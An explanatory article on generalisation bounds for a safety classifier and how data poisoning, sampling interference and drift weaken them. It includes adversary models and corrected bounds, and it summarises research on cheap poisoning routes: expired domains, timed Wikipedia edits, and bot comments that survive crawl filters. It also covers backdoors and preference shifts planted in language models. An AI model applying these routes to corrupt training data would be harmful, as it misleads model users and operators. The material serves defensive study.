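# Generalisation guarantees under data poisoning, sampling interference and distribution drift

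## What a generalisation bound promises and what it assumes

A generalisation bound gives an upper limit, at a stated level of confidence, on how often a machine-learning model will err on new data. The limit is the model's error rate on a sample plus a margin, and it applies to all the inputs that the sample represents. The statistician Wassily Hoeffding published the basic inequality in 1963. Around 1970, Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis extended the idea to models chosen using the sample itself.

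Whether the limit holds depends on how the sample was produced. Data poisoning is deliberate tampering with the examples. Sampling interference is anything that makes the choice of one example depend on the others, or on what somebody wants the sample to show. Distribution drift is a change over time in the inputs the model receives. Any of these can make the limit fail even though the calculation of the bound looks the same.

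### True error, sample error and the assumptions

Suppose each example is an input with its correct label, drawn from some distribution. A model's true error, R, is the probability that it errs on a new example from that distribution. Its sample error, r, is the fraction of the n examples in the sample on which it errs. We can calculate r from the sample, but we cannot observe R.

*Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (Seldin, 2025) states two assumptions that link a sample to new data. The first is that the examples are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that each is drawn separately from the same distribution. The second is that new data come from that distribution too, which fails when a language model learns from *The Wall Street Journal* and then has to deal with Twitter. A third assumption, that nobody has changed the data since they were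 drawn, usually goes unstated because a textbook defines the sample as whatever the draw produced.

Suppose an operator runs a classifier that flags unsafe requests to an online service. The operator draws 10,000 requests at random from the traffic, has people label them, and keeps them out of training. The classifier errs on 200 of them, so r is 2%. How large could R be?

### The bound for one fixed model

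Let Zᵢ equal 1 if the classifier errs on the i-th held-out example and 0 otherwise, so that r is the average of the Zᵢ. Seldin's version of the derivation bounds the probability that r is at least ε below R.

1. Each Zᵢ has expected value R. The same-distribution assumption enters here, since R is meant to be the error rate in use and the examples come from the distribution that the operator sampled. Distribution shift, a difference between the two, breaks this line, and drift breaks it a little more each month.
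2. For any λ > 0, the event R − r ≥ ε is the same event as exp(λ Σ(R − Zᵢ)) ≥ exp(λnε). By Markov's inequality, a non-negative quantity reaches a given level with probability at most its mean divided by that level. The probability in question is therefore at most exp(−λnε) · E[exp(λ Σ(R − Zᵢ))]. This line needs nothing from the data.
3. The expectation of the product equals the product of the expectations: E[Π exp(λ(R − Zᵢ))] = Π E[exp(λ(R − Zᵢ))]. This is where independence enters. Near-duplicate requests break it, and so does a user who floods the log or a person who steers which requests reach the sample.
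4. Each factor is at most exp(λ²/8). This is Hoeffding's lemma, and it uses only line 1 and the fact that Zᵢ lies between 0 and 1.
5. The whole expression is then at most exp(nλ²/8 − λnε). It is smallest at λ = 4ε, where it equals exp(−2nε²). Setting this equal to δ, the accepted probability of failure, gives ε = √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)).
6. With probability at least 1 − δ, then, R ≤ r + √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)), and the operator puts 200/10,000 in the place of r. Here the data must be as drawn. Lines 1 to 5 concern the sample that came out of the draw, while the 200 comes from a file on somebody's disk. If an attacker has altered 100 of the labels in that file, the untouched sample might have shown 300 errors.

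At 95% confidence, δ is 0.05 and the margin is √(ln 20/20,000) = 0.0122, or 1.22 percentage points. The classifier's true error is therefore at most 3.22%.

The 95% refers to the random draw of the sample. R is a fixed number, and at most one sample in twenty would put r more than 1.22 points below it. Raising the confidence to 99% widens the margin only to 1.52 points. Narrowing the margin takes many more examples, because it shrinks with the square root of n. At 95% confidence, halving it takes 40,000 examples, and reducing it to a tenth of a point takes about 1.5 million. The operator doesn't need to know what the traffic looks like, because the definition of a generalisation bound in *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) requires the inequality to hold for every distribution.

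Hoeffding's margin is also somewhat wider than necessary at low error rates, because it allows for the spread of a fair coin. Seldin derives a tighter inequality from the relative entropy between two coin biases. For 200 errors in 10,000, it gives a limit of 2.36% instead of 3.22%. The later calculations still use Hoeffding's margin because it doesn't depend on the sample error, which makes it easy to combine with other terms.

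Losing independence can slow the convergence of r to R or prevent it entirely. If the file held one request copied 10,000 times, r would be 0 or 100%, whatever R was, and a longer file would not help. But some dependence is harmless. Hoeffding proved that the same bound holds when an operator picks 10,000 distinct requests from a finite log, where the examples are slightly dependent because no request can come up twice.

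### What "held-out" requires

The derivation treats the classifier as fixed before the draw. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) does the same with a trained neural network, applying Hoeffding's inequality to a sample independent of the training data. The bound's validity does not depend on how the network was trained. Poisoned training data may have made the classifier worse, but the 3.22% figure still holds as long as the held-out sample is clean and separate. This is the main reason to prefer a held-out bound where poisoning is a concern.

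A test set is held-out only if it was not used to choose the model. Seldin's example is a team that tests one method on its test set, dislikes the result, tries a neural network on the same set and keeps whichever did better. The winner's test loss is then biased downwards, because the set was used to choose it. Public benchmarks have the same problem on a large scale, because many research groups choose among many models on the same examples.

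Cross-validation trains several models on overlapping parts of the data and tests each on the part left out. Because the models share training data, their scores depend on one another, and Gorriz (2026) warns in *When Is Accuracy Evidence?* against treating them as independent observations in such inequalities.

### Why a bound on training data must cover every candidate

Suppose the operator has no held-out sample and wants to use the training error instead. Seldin gives a simple example of how this fails. A learner must predict from a student's identity number whether the student's birthday falls on an even or an odd date. There are 2n students, the sample contains n draws, and the learner may use any table that maps identity numbers to answers. Some table fits the sample perfectly, so r is 0. But the learner can only guess for students outside the sample, who make up at least half of the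 total, so its true error averages at least 25%.

Line 1 of the derivation fails for a model that training chose because it did well on these same examples, since the expected value of Zᵢ is then below R. The usual repair is to prove a limit that holds simultaneously for every model the learner might have chosen, including the one it did choose. With M candidates, the limit for each is allowed to fail with probability δ/M. The probability that any of these limits fails is then at most δ (this step is called a union bound), and the margin becomes √(ln(M/δ)/(2n)).

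The margin grows slowly with M because M sits inside a logarithm. If the operator had tried 1,000 versions of the classifier on the 10,000 requests and kept the best, the margin would be 2.23 points instead of 1.22. For a million versions it would be 2.90. However, the list of versions has to exist before anyone looks at the scores, or M is wrong.

Most classes of models are infinite, so bounds for them use the VC dimension, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis, instead of the number of models. This is the size, d, of the largest set of points that models in the class can label in every possible way. Straight lines through the origin of a plane can split two suitably placed points in all four ways, but they can produce at most six of the eight labellings of three points, so their VC dimension is 2. For linear classifiers whose boundary need not pass through the origin, it is the number of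 input features plus one. The VC dimension can replace the count because models that label a sample identically cannot be distinguished on it, and a class of VC dimension d produces at most m^d + 1 labellings of m points.

The proof uses an imaginary second sample of the same size, called a ghost sample. If some model's error on the real sample is ε below its true error, then with probability at least one half its error on the ghost sample exceeds its error on the real one by at least ε/2. This step requires the ghost sample to reflect the model's error in use, so distribution shift breaks it. The proof then pools the 2n examples and splits them at random into two halves, which changes no probabilities if real and ghost examples are interchangeable. Poisoning breaks this step because all the altered examples are in the real half. Dependence also breaks it, because the random split separates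 examples that arrived together. A union bound over the at most (2n)^d + 1 labellings completes the proof and gives a margin of √(8 ln(2((2n)^d + 1)/δ)/n).

These margins are far wider than the held-out ones. A linear classifier with nine features has d = 10, and on 10,000 training examples at 95% confidence its margin is 28.7 points. With the same sample size and confidence, the margin exceeds 100 points once d reaches 126, which makes the bound vacuous. Sharper proofs remove the logarithm of n and leave a margin of order √(d/n), apart from a term for the confidence. On this scaling, a class with twice the VC dimension needs twice the data for the same margin.

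The √(d/n) rate applies to agnostic learning, which doesn't assume that any model in the class is free of errors. In realisable learning, some model in the class makes no errors, and the rate improves to d/n, up to a logarithmic factor. The case of one fixed model shows why. If its true error is above ε, it classifies n independent examples correctly with probability at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is less than exp(−nε). A classifier with no errors on 10,000 held-out requests would therefore have a true error of at most ln 20/10,000, or 0.03%, with 95% confidence. The operator's classifier made 200 errors, and disagreement among human labellers about what is unsafe would probably prevent any classifier from making none.

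When the VC dimension is infinite, no bound of this type exists. Seldin proves that for any sample size there are distributions on which the largest gap between true and sample error in the class averages at least 25 points. Large neural networks have a finite VC dimension, but usually one so large compared with the sample that the bound is just as empty. Two other families of bound charge for the model that training reached and leave the rest of the class out of the price:

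- A PAC-Bayes bound covers a model drawn at random from a distribution ρ that may depend on the data, and its margin, √((KL(ρ‖π) + ln(2√n/δ))/(2n)), grows with the relative entropy KL between ρ and a distribution π fixed in advance.
- A compression bound covers a model that fits into k bits under a code fixed in advance, with margin √((k ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/(2n)), and is one route by which researchers have obtained bounds below 100% for language models.

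A model compressed to 1,000 bytes would still have a margin of 52.7 points on 10,000 examples. Both proofs apply a Hoeffding-type inequality to each fixed model, so they use the assumptions at the same steps as before. They also require that the distribution π, or the code, not depend on the sample. A π built around a pretrained model violates this requirement if the pretraining data included the sample.

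Bounds on training data hold for every model in the class, so they apply even if an attacker influenced which model was chosen. But the sample error must be measured on clean examples, which a poisoned training set does not provide. An operator who can set aside a clean sample should do so, although this leaves 10,000 labelled requests that training cannot use.

### Average error and where the errors fall

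R is a single average over all requests. If 2% of the traffic is unsafe, a classifier that never flags anything errs on about 200 requests in 10,000, and the limit on its true error is the same 3.22%. To limit the share of unsafe requests that get through, the operator has to apply the bound to the unsafe requests alone. If the sample contains 200 of them, n is 200 and the margin rises to 8.7 points.

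The same goes for any smaller group. A topic that makes up 1% of the traffic could have an error rate of 100% without violating the limit. Random requests would trigger those errors at the average rate, but an adversary who finds the topic can send only requests about it.

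## Deciding who can change the data, when and how much

The 3.22% limit on the classifier's true error holds only if nobody has tampered with the operator's file. If somebody could have, the operator has to add a correction whose size depends on what that person could do. Which known results on poisoning apply to training data also depends on who can change the data, when and how much.

### The choices that define an adversary

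An attacker may add examples, remove them, replace them with others, or change only the labels. *On the power of adaptivity in statistical adversaries* (Blanc, Lange and colleagues, 2022) calls the first three additive, subtractive and "nasty" noise, where nasty noise lets the attacker change any examples up to a set fraction. Changing only the labels is called agnostic noise. *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent* (Blanc and Valiant, 2026) puts all of these into one framework by giving each change a weight. Leaving an example alone has weight 0, and the average weight over the sample may not exceed 1. If every replacement has weight 1/η, the attacker can change at most a fraction η of the examples. An infinite weight rules a change out, so the framework limits an attacker to relabelling by giving any change to an input infinite weight.

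The poisoning budget can be a fraction of the sample, η, or a fixed number of examples. A dishonest contractor who does 1% of the labelling can corrupt 1% of the sample, whatever its size. Someone who can afford 100 fake accounts is limited to a fixed number of examples, which make up a smaller share of the sample as it grows.

If an attacker poisons only the training data, measuring the model's error on clean held-out data still gives a valid result. Changing the held-out data makes that measurement wrong without affecting the model. An attacker who can change both can train a fault into the model and then hide it.

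Attackers also differ in what they know. An adaptive adversary sees the drawn sample before acting. An oblivious one has to commit beforehand, so all it can do is alter the distribution that the sample comes from. Leslie Valiant's malicious noise model of 1985 lies in between: the attacker sees the examples that came earlier but none of the later ones, which is roughly the position of somebody posting to a live feed. An attacker may also know the target input, the particular request on which it wants the model to fail, and can then spend its whole budget there. Finally, it may know the learner's random seed, the number from which software generates its random choices. With the seed, it can work out which examples will go into the held-out file. (An attacker who influences only which examples the draw selects, and alters none of them, needs separate treatment.)

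The table gives starting assumptions for four common data routes, based on who handles the data on each route. An operator that knows more about its own suppliers and staff should use that knowledge instead.

| Data route | Possible changes | Budget | Data exposed | What the attacker knows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web crawl | Add pages or comments; replace content at addresses it controls | A count, limited by money and effort | Mostly training | The list of addresses, if public; its own target; not the seed |
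| User feedback | Add ratings and corrections | A count of accounts, or a fraction if fake users keep pace with real ones | Training, and held-out data if feedback supplies the labels | Its own contributions and target; not the seed |
| Bought labels | Relabel | A fraction: the share of the work in dishonest hands | Both | The inputs it labels, possibly including a target; not the seed |
| Internal logs | Outsiders add requests; insiders can make any change | A count for outsiders; for insiders, whatever their access permits | Both | Outsiders know their own requests; insiders may know the sample, the target and the seed |

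### Correcting the held-out bound

Suppose an attacker can replace or relabel at most a fraction η of the n held-out examples. Let r be the error rate on the sample as drawn and r′ the rate that the operator measures. Each changed example can remove at most one error from the count, so at most ηn errors can disappear, and r ≤ r′ + η. Hoeffding's inequality applies to r as before. With probability at least 1 − δ, therefore,

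R ≤ r′ + η + √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)).

With 1% corruption, the limit for the operator's classifier rises from 3.22% to 2% + 1% + 1.22% = 4.22%.

The bound r ≤ r′ + η holds for every sample and every set of changes within the budget, so it holds whether or not the attacker is adaptive. The correction η cannot be smaller in general, because an attacker who knows which requests the classifier got wrong can use every change to hide an error. Careless labelling usually raises the measured error instead. Flipping 1% of the labels at random would raise a measured error of 2% to about 3%, since most of the flips would hit requests that the classifier got right.

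An attacker who can only add examples does much less harm to this measurement than one who can replace them, because adding easy requests dilutes the errors but cannot remove any. If 100 of the 10,000 requests are additions, all 200 errors may be among the 9,900 genuine requests, which gives an error rate of 2.02% and a limit of 3.25%. Removal is almost as bad as replacement. If the attacker deleted 101 errors from an original 10,101 requests, the limit is 4.20%. However, an operator who had kept a list of the requests it drew would notice that some were missing.

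More data reduces the effect of an attacker who can corrupt a fixed number of requests, but not of one who can corrupt a fixed fraction. If the attacker can always corrupt 1% of requests, the limit stays above 3% however many the operator labels. If the attacker can corrupt only 100 requests, a sample of 40,000 with the same measured error has a correction of 0.25 points and a limit of 2.86%.

The correction can be far larger for a small group. The sample contains 200 unsafe requests, and if an attacker made all 100 changes to them, the correction to the error rate on unsafe requests could reach 50 percentage points.

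Adding η also corrects a bound that is computed from training data and covers every model in the class, because r ≤ r′ + η holds for each of those models. The corrected bound limits the error of the trained model, but it does not determine how much better the model would have been without the poison.

The operator cannot estimate η from the file, because a file with 100 well-chosen changes looks just like an unaltered file from a better classifier. The operator has to base the estimate on who had access.

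### Attackers who have seen the sample

Counting errors is safe against an adaptive attacker because the count is an average, and each example moves it only slightly. Other calculations are more fragile. Blanc and colleagues give the example of an algorithm that reports whether the number of heads in a series of fair coin tosses is divisible by 100. An oblivious attacker with a small budget can hardly change the probability of a yes. But an adaptive attacker can count the heads and get either answer by changing at most 50 tosses. Blanc and colleagues also prove that algorithms that use the data only through averages (statistical query algorithms) behave about the same against both kinds of attacker.

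Blanc and Valiant extend the equivalence to all algorithms, at the cost of a larger sample. Their construction starts from any algorithm that takes n examples:

1. Draw a larger sample of m examples.
2. Let the adaptive adversary corrupt it within its budget.
3. Choose n of the m examples at random, without replacement, and run the algorithm on those.

For any yes-or-no test of the algorithm's output, such as whether its answer is accurate, the maximum probability of a yes under the adaptive adversary is within ε of the maximum under an oblivious adversary against the original algorithm. The same is true for a no. An m of order n⁴(ln q)²/ε⁴ is enough, where q is the largest number of forms the adversary can give one example, including the unchanged form. For deletion, or for relabelling with two labels, q is 2.

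In the coin example, the attacker can fix the number of heads in the whole file but cannot control the number in a random part of it. The proof must also cover attacks that no single oblivious attack could imitate. Suppose the attacker may change half of the tosses and always flips the rarer side, so that the file is all heads or all tails. A subsample of two tosses is then two heads or two tails with equal probability, which independent tosses of one coin cannot produce. However, choosing at random between two oblivious attacks, one with a coin that always lands heads and one with a coin that always lands tails, produces exactly this result. Blanc and Valiant show that a random mixture of oblivious attacks can always come close to the adaptive one. At least one attack in the mixture must do as well as the mixture's average, so the adaptive attacker gains almost nothing over an oblivious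 one.

An operator can't calculate much with this theorem. For n = 10,000, q = 2 and ε = 0.05, the formula gives about 8 × 10²⁰ requests, leaving out a constant that the theorem does not specify. Some growth in sample size is unavoidable. Blanc and Valiant describe a task, estimating how many values a uniform distribution covers, in which adaptive deletions raise the required sample from n to roughly n². The best possible exponent is therefore between 2 and 4. They also cite later work on an infinite set of possible examples, where a finite sample is enough against oblivious additions but not against adaptive ones.

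The construction also needs a secret seed. With a budget of 1%, an attacker can change 10,000 of a million requests, enough to replace an entire subsample of 10,000 if it knows which requests will be in it. A random subsample of a file that is 1% corrupt is also about 1% corrupt, so subsampling leaves the one-point correction in place, and the smaller n widens the margin. The operator should therefore measure error on the whole file.

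Blanc and Valiant interpret their result as showing that keeping a dataset private does not give much more robustness than publishing it. That is fair up to polynomial factors, but a factor of n³ is enormous at realistic sample sizes, so the theorem is a poor reason to publish a test set.

### Cheap access to web-scale datasets

Most early research on poisoning assumed that an attacker could change a training set and studied the effects. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) asked whether an outsider could make such changes, and found two cheap ways to do so.

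Many image datasets are lists of web addresses with captions, and users download the images themselves. When the domain behind an address expires, anyone can buy it and serve a different picture. Carlini and colleagues looked up every domain in ten such datasets and priced the ones for sale in August 2022. For $60, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, about 40,000 images. For $1,000, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.02% to 0.79% of the images, depending on the dataset, with older datasets more exposed. Known attacks often needed to control only 0.01% of the data, although some also changed the captions, which the buyer of a domain cannot do.

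The other way to change the data is through snapshots of sites that anyone can edit. Wikipedia's editors revert vandalism within minutes on average, but the official snapshot process copies articles in a documented order. An attacker can therefore predict to the minute when a given article will be copied and edit it just before.

These figures are now out of date. Six of the ten datasets have adopted the recommended integrity checks, which compare each download with a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of the original file. However, the checks also reject images that a site's owner has only resized. For snapshots, Carlini and colleagues recommended visiting articles in random order or waiting until moderators have had time to act.

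### Whether planted comments survive filtering

Both methods depend on sources that the attacker can identify in advance, and such sources are a small part of a modern corpus. Wikipedia supplies 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, an open training corpus. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, studied the ordinary web pages that supply most of the rest. Their attacker posts comments automatically and does not know which pages a crawler will visit. Their analysis, HalfLife, multiplies three probabilities:

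- **The page takes comments.** Among 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive that feeds many training sets, 3.4% had comments.
- **The comment survives text extraction.** Graf and colleagues replaced real comments in archived pages with question-and-answer texts averaging 37.5 words. The extraction tool kept 71.9% of them.
- **The page passes the filters.** Rules on matters such as length and repetition let through 28.8% of pages, the language filter 40.4% of those, and the quality classifier 47.1% of what remained. Together that is 5.5%.

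The product is 0.13%, though the paper's introduction gives 0.15%. An attacker who wanted 250 poisoned documents in the corpus, which has been enough to plant backdoors in experiments, would have to try about 190,000 pages. Only about 6,300 of those would have comments, so an attacker who could find such pages beforehand would need far fewer attempts.

Graf and colleagues point out that 0.13% is more than Wikipedia's share of Dolma 3. The comparison is loose because the 0.13% assumes an attacker who comments on every page that allows it, and because it is a share of crawled pages, while Wikipedia's is a share of documents that survived filtering. The η that matters for training is the poisoned share of the surviving documents, which depends on how many poisoned and clean pages the filters discard.

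The estimate could also be too high because the team posted comments only on its own test sites and could not tell from archived pages whether a live site would have blocked a bot. The team also used only one set of filters, and the large AI companies may use stricter ones. It tested advertisements as an alternative, but they failed completely because their content does not appear in the text that such crawlers extract.

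To test whether planted text would affect a model's preferences, Graf and colleagues trained models of up to 1.3 billion parameters on data in which 0.001% to 0.1% of the tokens (word fragments) favoured one company over a rival. At 0.001%, the largest model preferred that company in 63.7% of comparisons, against 52.5% for a model trained on clean data. Instruction tuning on clean data reduced this gap from 11.2 percentage points to 2.3. The models are small by current standards, so it is uncertain how much of the effect would remain in a large commercial model.

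### Propaganda networks and public campaigns

Some material of this kind is already in the archives. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) counted pages from the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites, in Common Crawl. The English-language site had 37 archived pages in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. Even if all 40,000 were in one monthly release of about 2 billion pages, they would be only 0.002% of it.

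It is harder to establish whether models learned from them. DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council, gave an open Meta model the first sentence of a 2023 article by the Russian broadcaster RT, and the model completed it almost word for word. DFRLab could not get the model to reproduce anything from another Russian operation with nearly 10,000 archived pages. Meta's filters may have removed those pages, or the model may have trained on them without memorising them. The test could not show whether the model had learned from Pravda, because most Pravda articles appeared after the model's training data ended.

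Opponents of AI have also started to poison data openly. Futurism reported in January 2026 on Poison Fountain, which gives website owners links to hide in their pages. The links lead crawlers to a practically endless supply of deliberately buggy code. The claim that the project's members work for major US AI companies rests on one anonymous source, who spoke to *The Register*. A Reddit group devoted to data poisoning, also created in January, had 46,000 followers by August, according to AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026).

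The group's best-known success is a false AI summary on the search engine DuckDuckGo that reportedly told users Donald Trump had died of rabies. Forsal.pl's *Czy można zmanipulować sztuczną inteligencję?* says the system may have taken the story from Reddit. A search summary usually draws on pages fetched when the user asks, so this is weak evidence that any model learned the story in training. An operator can block a bad source from search results at once, but removing something a model learned in training may require retraining the model.

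None of these reports measures an effect on a trained model. Futurism notes that nobody knows how many sites will adopt Poison Fountain's method, or how easily AI companies can filter the code out. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* argues that large commercial models are hard to poison, and that narrower systems in hospitals, banks and government agencies are more exposed because they often rely on smaller datasets with fewer checks. The operator's held-out file is also small, and altering 100 labels corrupts 1% of it.

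## Working out how much error poisoned training data can force

Adding η to the bound does not show how much poisoned training data could harm the classifier, or whether a better training method could have prevented that harm. Mathematical answers exist for the worst case, and they depend heavily on whether the attacker targets one particular input.

### Poison that makes two worlds look the same

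Suppose an attacker supplies 1% of the operator's 10,000 training examples, and some of the traffic consists of questions about picking locks. In world A the correct label for these questions is "safe", and in world B it is "unsafe". The two worlds are otherwise identical. The attacker wants the training file to look the same in both.

Under Valiant's malicious noise model, each example independently has probability η of coming from the attacker, who cannot choose which genuine examples are replaced. At η = 1%, about 9,900 of 10,000 examples are genuine. If one genuine request in 99 is about lock-picking, the file has about 100 such questions with the correct label. The attacker adds about 100 more with the wrong label. The file then has about 100 lock-picking questions marked "safe" and 100 marked "unsafe", whether the correct label is "safe" or "unsafe". The exact counts vary, but each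 possible file has the same probability in both cases.

A learner that labels these questions "safe" is right in world A and wrong in world B, and the reverse holds for "unsafe". Its probabilities of being wrong in A and in B therefore add up to 1, so at least one is 50% or more. So no learner can guarantee an error below 1/99, or 1.01%, with more than 50% confidence in both worlds. In general, the unavoidable error is η/(1 − η), the share of traffic at which the attacker's examples balance the genuine ones. In *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, Kearns and Li (1993) proved limits of this kind for many classes of models and named the technique the method of induced distributions.

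More data would not help. In a file of a million examples, about 10,000 lock-picking questions would have each label, and the learner would still have no basis for choosing between them.

Under nasty noise, which Nader Bshouty, Nadav Eiron and Eyal Kushilevitz introduced in 2002, the attacker picks which examples to change, and this doubles the unavoidable error to 2η. If 2% of the traffic is about lock-picking, the file has about 200 such questions, and the attacker relabels 100 of them, leaving about as many wrong labels as correct ones. Each change removes a correct label and adds a wrong one, so the same number of changes can balance a group twice as large.

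Random labelling errors are much less harmful. If 1% of all labels were flipped at random, only about two of the 200 lock-picking questions would have the wrong label, and a majority vote would still give the right label. Dana Angluin and Philip Laird introduced this milder model, and Kearns and Li note that learners can tolerate high rates of such errors.

A learner that picks the model with the fewest errors on the poisoned file matches the 2η limit, apart from sampling error. Poison can raise the best model's error rate on the file by at most η and lower the chosen model's by at most η, so the chosen model's error rate on the untouched sample is at most 2η above the best model's. Allowing for the usual margin for the class of models turns this into a limit on true error. The argument also works in the agnostic case, where even the best model makes errors.

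But finding the model with the fewest errors can take too much computing time. Kearns and Li show this for monomials, rules that require several features to be present at once. Designing an efficient algorithm that outputs monomials and tolerates close to the highest possible noise rate is at least as hard as improving the known approximations for set cover, a standard hard problem. They also prove that, for some classes of rules, a learner tolerates a lower rate of poison when it sees only positive or only negative examples. An operator who trained only on unsafe requests might have this problem.

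### Attackers who know the target

An attacker who wants one particular request to get through has no need to lower the classifier's accuracy in general. The standard model of targeted poisoning is a game:

1. A training sample and a target, which is one more request with its correct label, come independently from the same distribution.
2. The attacker sees both and changes up to a fraction η of the sample.
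3. The learner trains on the changed sample without knowing the target.
4. The attacker wins if the trained model errs on the target.

The error in this game is the attacker's probability of winning. If it is 10%, about one random target in ten is vulnerable. The attacker can poison the file differently for each target, so a classifier trained on any one poisoned file may have an average error much lower than 10%. The game draws the target at random, so an attacker who can choose its own target may win far more often by looking for a vulnerable one.

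Gao, Karbasi and Mahmoody (2021), in *Learning and certification under instance-targeted poisoning*, showed that learning remains possible if the attacker's share of the data shrinks towards zero as the sample grows. One of their learners trains on only a small random part of the data. If the attacker changes b of n examples, the learner trains on √(n/b) examples, and the probability that any of these is poisoned is at most √(b/n). As b/n shrinks, the learner therefore trains on more examples and is less likely to include a poisoned one. With ten changes among 10,000 examples, it trains on about 32, and the probability is at most 3.2%. With ten changes among a million, it trains on about 316, and the bound falls to 0.32%.

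This fails when the attacker controls a fixed fraction. At η = 0.1%, the learner trains on 32 examples however large the file is. Gao and colleagues prove that no method can in general drive the error to zero against such an attacker, even for linear classifiers, and they warn that the error could reach 100%.

### Why the VC dimension multiplies the damage

*On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* (Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues, 2022) works out how much error an adversary can force by poisoning a fraction η of the training data. In the realisable case, where some model in the class makes no errors, the best achievable error is of order dη, where d is the VC dimension of the class.

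Their lower bound uses rare inputs. For example, a linear classifier with nine features has d = 10, and an attacker who can change ten of 10,000 training examples has η = 0.1%. Suppose there are nine rare kinds of request, each making up 0.05% of the traffic, and the class of models can label them in every possible way, so the correct labels for eight of them give no information about the ninth. Each kind appears about five times in the training set. Once the attacker knows which kind the target belongs to, ten changes are enough to relabel every example of that kind in about 98.6% of training sets. The learner then has no evidence of the target's correct label, and for at least one way of labelling the nine kinds it errs on at least half of such targets. The nine kinds make up 0.45% of the traffic, so the attacker can force an error of at least 0.22%.

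Without knowing the target, the attacker could spoil only about two of the nine kinds with the same ten changes. Knowing the target lets it use all ten changes on the kind that matters, and the number of kinds grows with d.

For the upper bound, Hanneke and colleagues split the file into about 7ηn parts, train a model on each and take a majority vote. The operator's file would give 70 parts of about 143 examples:

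1. The attacker's ten changes can affect at most ten of the 70 models, or one in seven.
2. A good learner trained on 143 clean examples has an average error of at most d/(143 + 1), or about 7%.
3. By Markov's inequality, the probability that a sixth or more of the 70 clean models err on the target is at most six times 7%, or 42%.
4. Otherwise fewer than a sixth would have erred anyway and the attacker can corrupt at most a seventh. The wrong votes stay below a third, and the majority is right.

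This gives a general limit of 42dη on the error. The learner makes no random choices, so the attacker gains nothing by knowing how it works. The size of the majority lets the learner certify individual predictions. The limit also narrows the warning about 100% error, which a learner of this kind can reach in the realisable case only if dη is at least 1/42.

### Why predictable learners fail on ambiguous inputs

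The agnostic case is much worse. Suppose human labellers disagree about one kind of request, so that a random example of it is labelled "unsafe" with probability p. A learner that knew p would always predict the more likely label and err with probability min(p, 1 − p). A learner's excess error is its error rate minus this minimum.

An obvious method is to predict the side that came up more often in the file. If the coin is fair and the file has 10,000 tosses, the number of heads lies within 100 of 5,000 about 95% of the time. An attacker who knows the target toss and can change 1% of the file can therefore almost always make the wrong side the majority. The learner is then wrong on nearly every target, whereas random guessing would be wrong on half. In a larger file, the attacker needs to change a smaller fraction of the tosses. With a million tosses, the number of heads usually lies within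 1,000 of 500,000, so changing 0.1% is enough.

Hanneke and colleagues proved that every deterministic learner has this weakness. If the learner predicts heads from a file of all tails, or the reverse, it fails without any attack. For any other learner, the probability that it predicts heads moves continuously from 0 to 1 as the coin's bias does, so at some bias it is exactly one half. A theorem by Michel Talagrand implies that, at this bias, almost every file is within about √(n ln 2n) changes of one that produces the prediction the attacker wants. For 10,000 tosses this is 315 changes, or 3.1% of the file.

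The result matters most where labels are nearly evenly split. Hanneke and colleagues also give a deterministic learner whose error is at most a constant times the best model's error, plus a constant times dη. If the constants are small, this bound can still be useful to an operator whose best model errs on 2% of requests. The constant multiplying the best model's error cannot be below 2 in general, and its exact value is unknown.

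### The poisoned-coin argument

Hanneke and colleagues left open whether a learner could do better by making random choices. *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues, 2025) showed that it can, and that the best achievable excess error is of order √(dη), up to logarithmic factors. The proof of the lower bound starts with a single coin, and the version below uses a poisoning budget η of 1%, so √η is 10%.

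1. Replace the attacker with a weaker one. It sees the target toss and then shifts the coin's bias by up to one percentage point, and the learner receives n tosses of the shifted coin. An attacker who edits tosses can imitate this by flipping some of them at random. It needs about ηn changes on average and very rarely more than 2ηn. Whatever error the weaker attacker can force, a real one can force with twice the budget, apart from a negligible term.
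2. Let F(p) be the probability that the learner predicts heads after seeing n untouched tosses of a coin with bias p.
3. At p = 60%, predicting heads gives an error of 40% and predicting tails gives 60%. If the learner predicted tails more than a quarter of the time, its excess error would be above 5 points without any attack. Assume, then, that F(60%) is at least 75%. For the same reason, assume that F(40%) is at most 25%.
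4. Between p = 40% and p = 60%, F rises by at least 50 points. Cut this range into ten stretches of two points each. Over at least one of them, F rises by 5 points or more. Let p* be its midpoint.
5. Give the coin the bias p*. If the target is heads, the attacker shifts the bias down to p* − η, and if it is tails, up to p* + η. The learner's error is p*(1 − F(p* − η)) + (1 − p*)F(p* + η).
6. Subtracting min(p*, 1 − p*) leaves an excess error of at least half of F(p* + η) − F(p* − η). That is at least 2.5 points.

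For a general budget η, the range runs from 1/2 − √η to 1/2 + √η and contains about 1/√η stretches of length 2η. The excess error is at least about √η/4. This bound does not depend on the sample size, so a larger sample does not help.

The learner faces a trade-off in how steeply F rises. If F rises slowly, the learner often predicts the less likely side on clean data, but if F rises steeply, a small shift in the bias changes the prediction. F is very steep for a majority vote over all 10,000 tosses, where shifting the bias from 50% to 51% raises the probability of predicting heads from 50% to about 98%.

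A majority vote over 100 tosses picked at random from the file responds much more gradually, so the same shift raises the probability only to about 58%. However, this vote adds up to about 1.7 percentage points of excess error on clean data, because 100 tosses sometimes give the wrong majority when the true bias is close to 50%. For a single coin, a subsample of about 1/η tosses achieves the √η rate.

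For a class of VC dimension d, Chornomaz and colleagues use d coins, which appear equally often. With ten coins and 10,000 examples, each coin has about 1,000 tosses. An attacker who can change ten examples can choose them all from the target's coin, where they make up 1% of the tosses. In general, an attacker who can change a fraction η of all examples can change a fraction dη of that coin's tosses, and the single-coin argument then gives an excess error of order √(dη).

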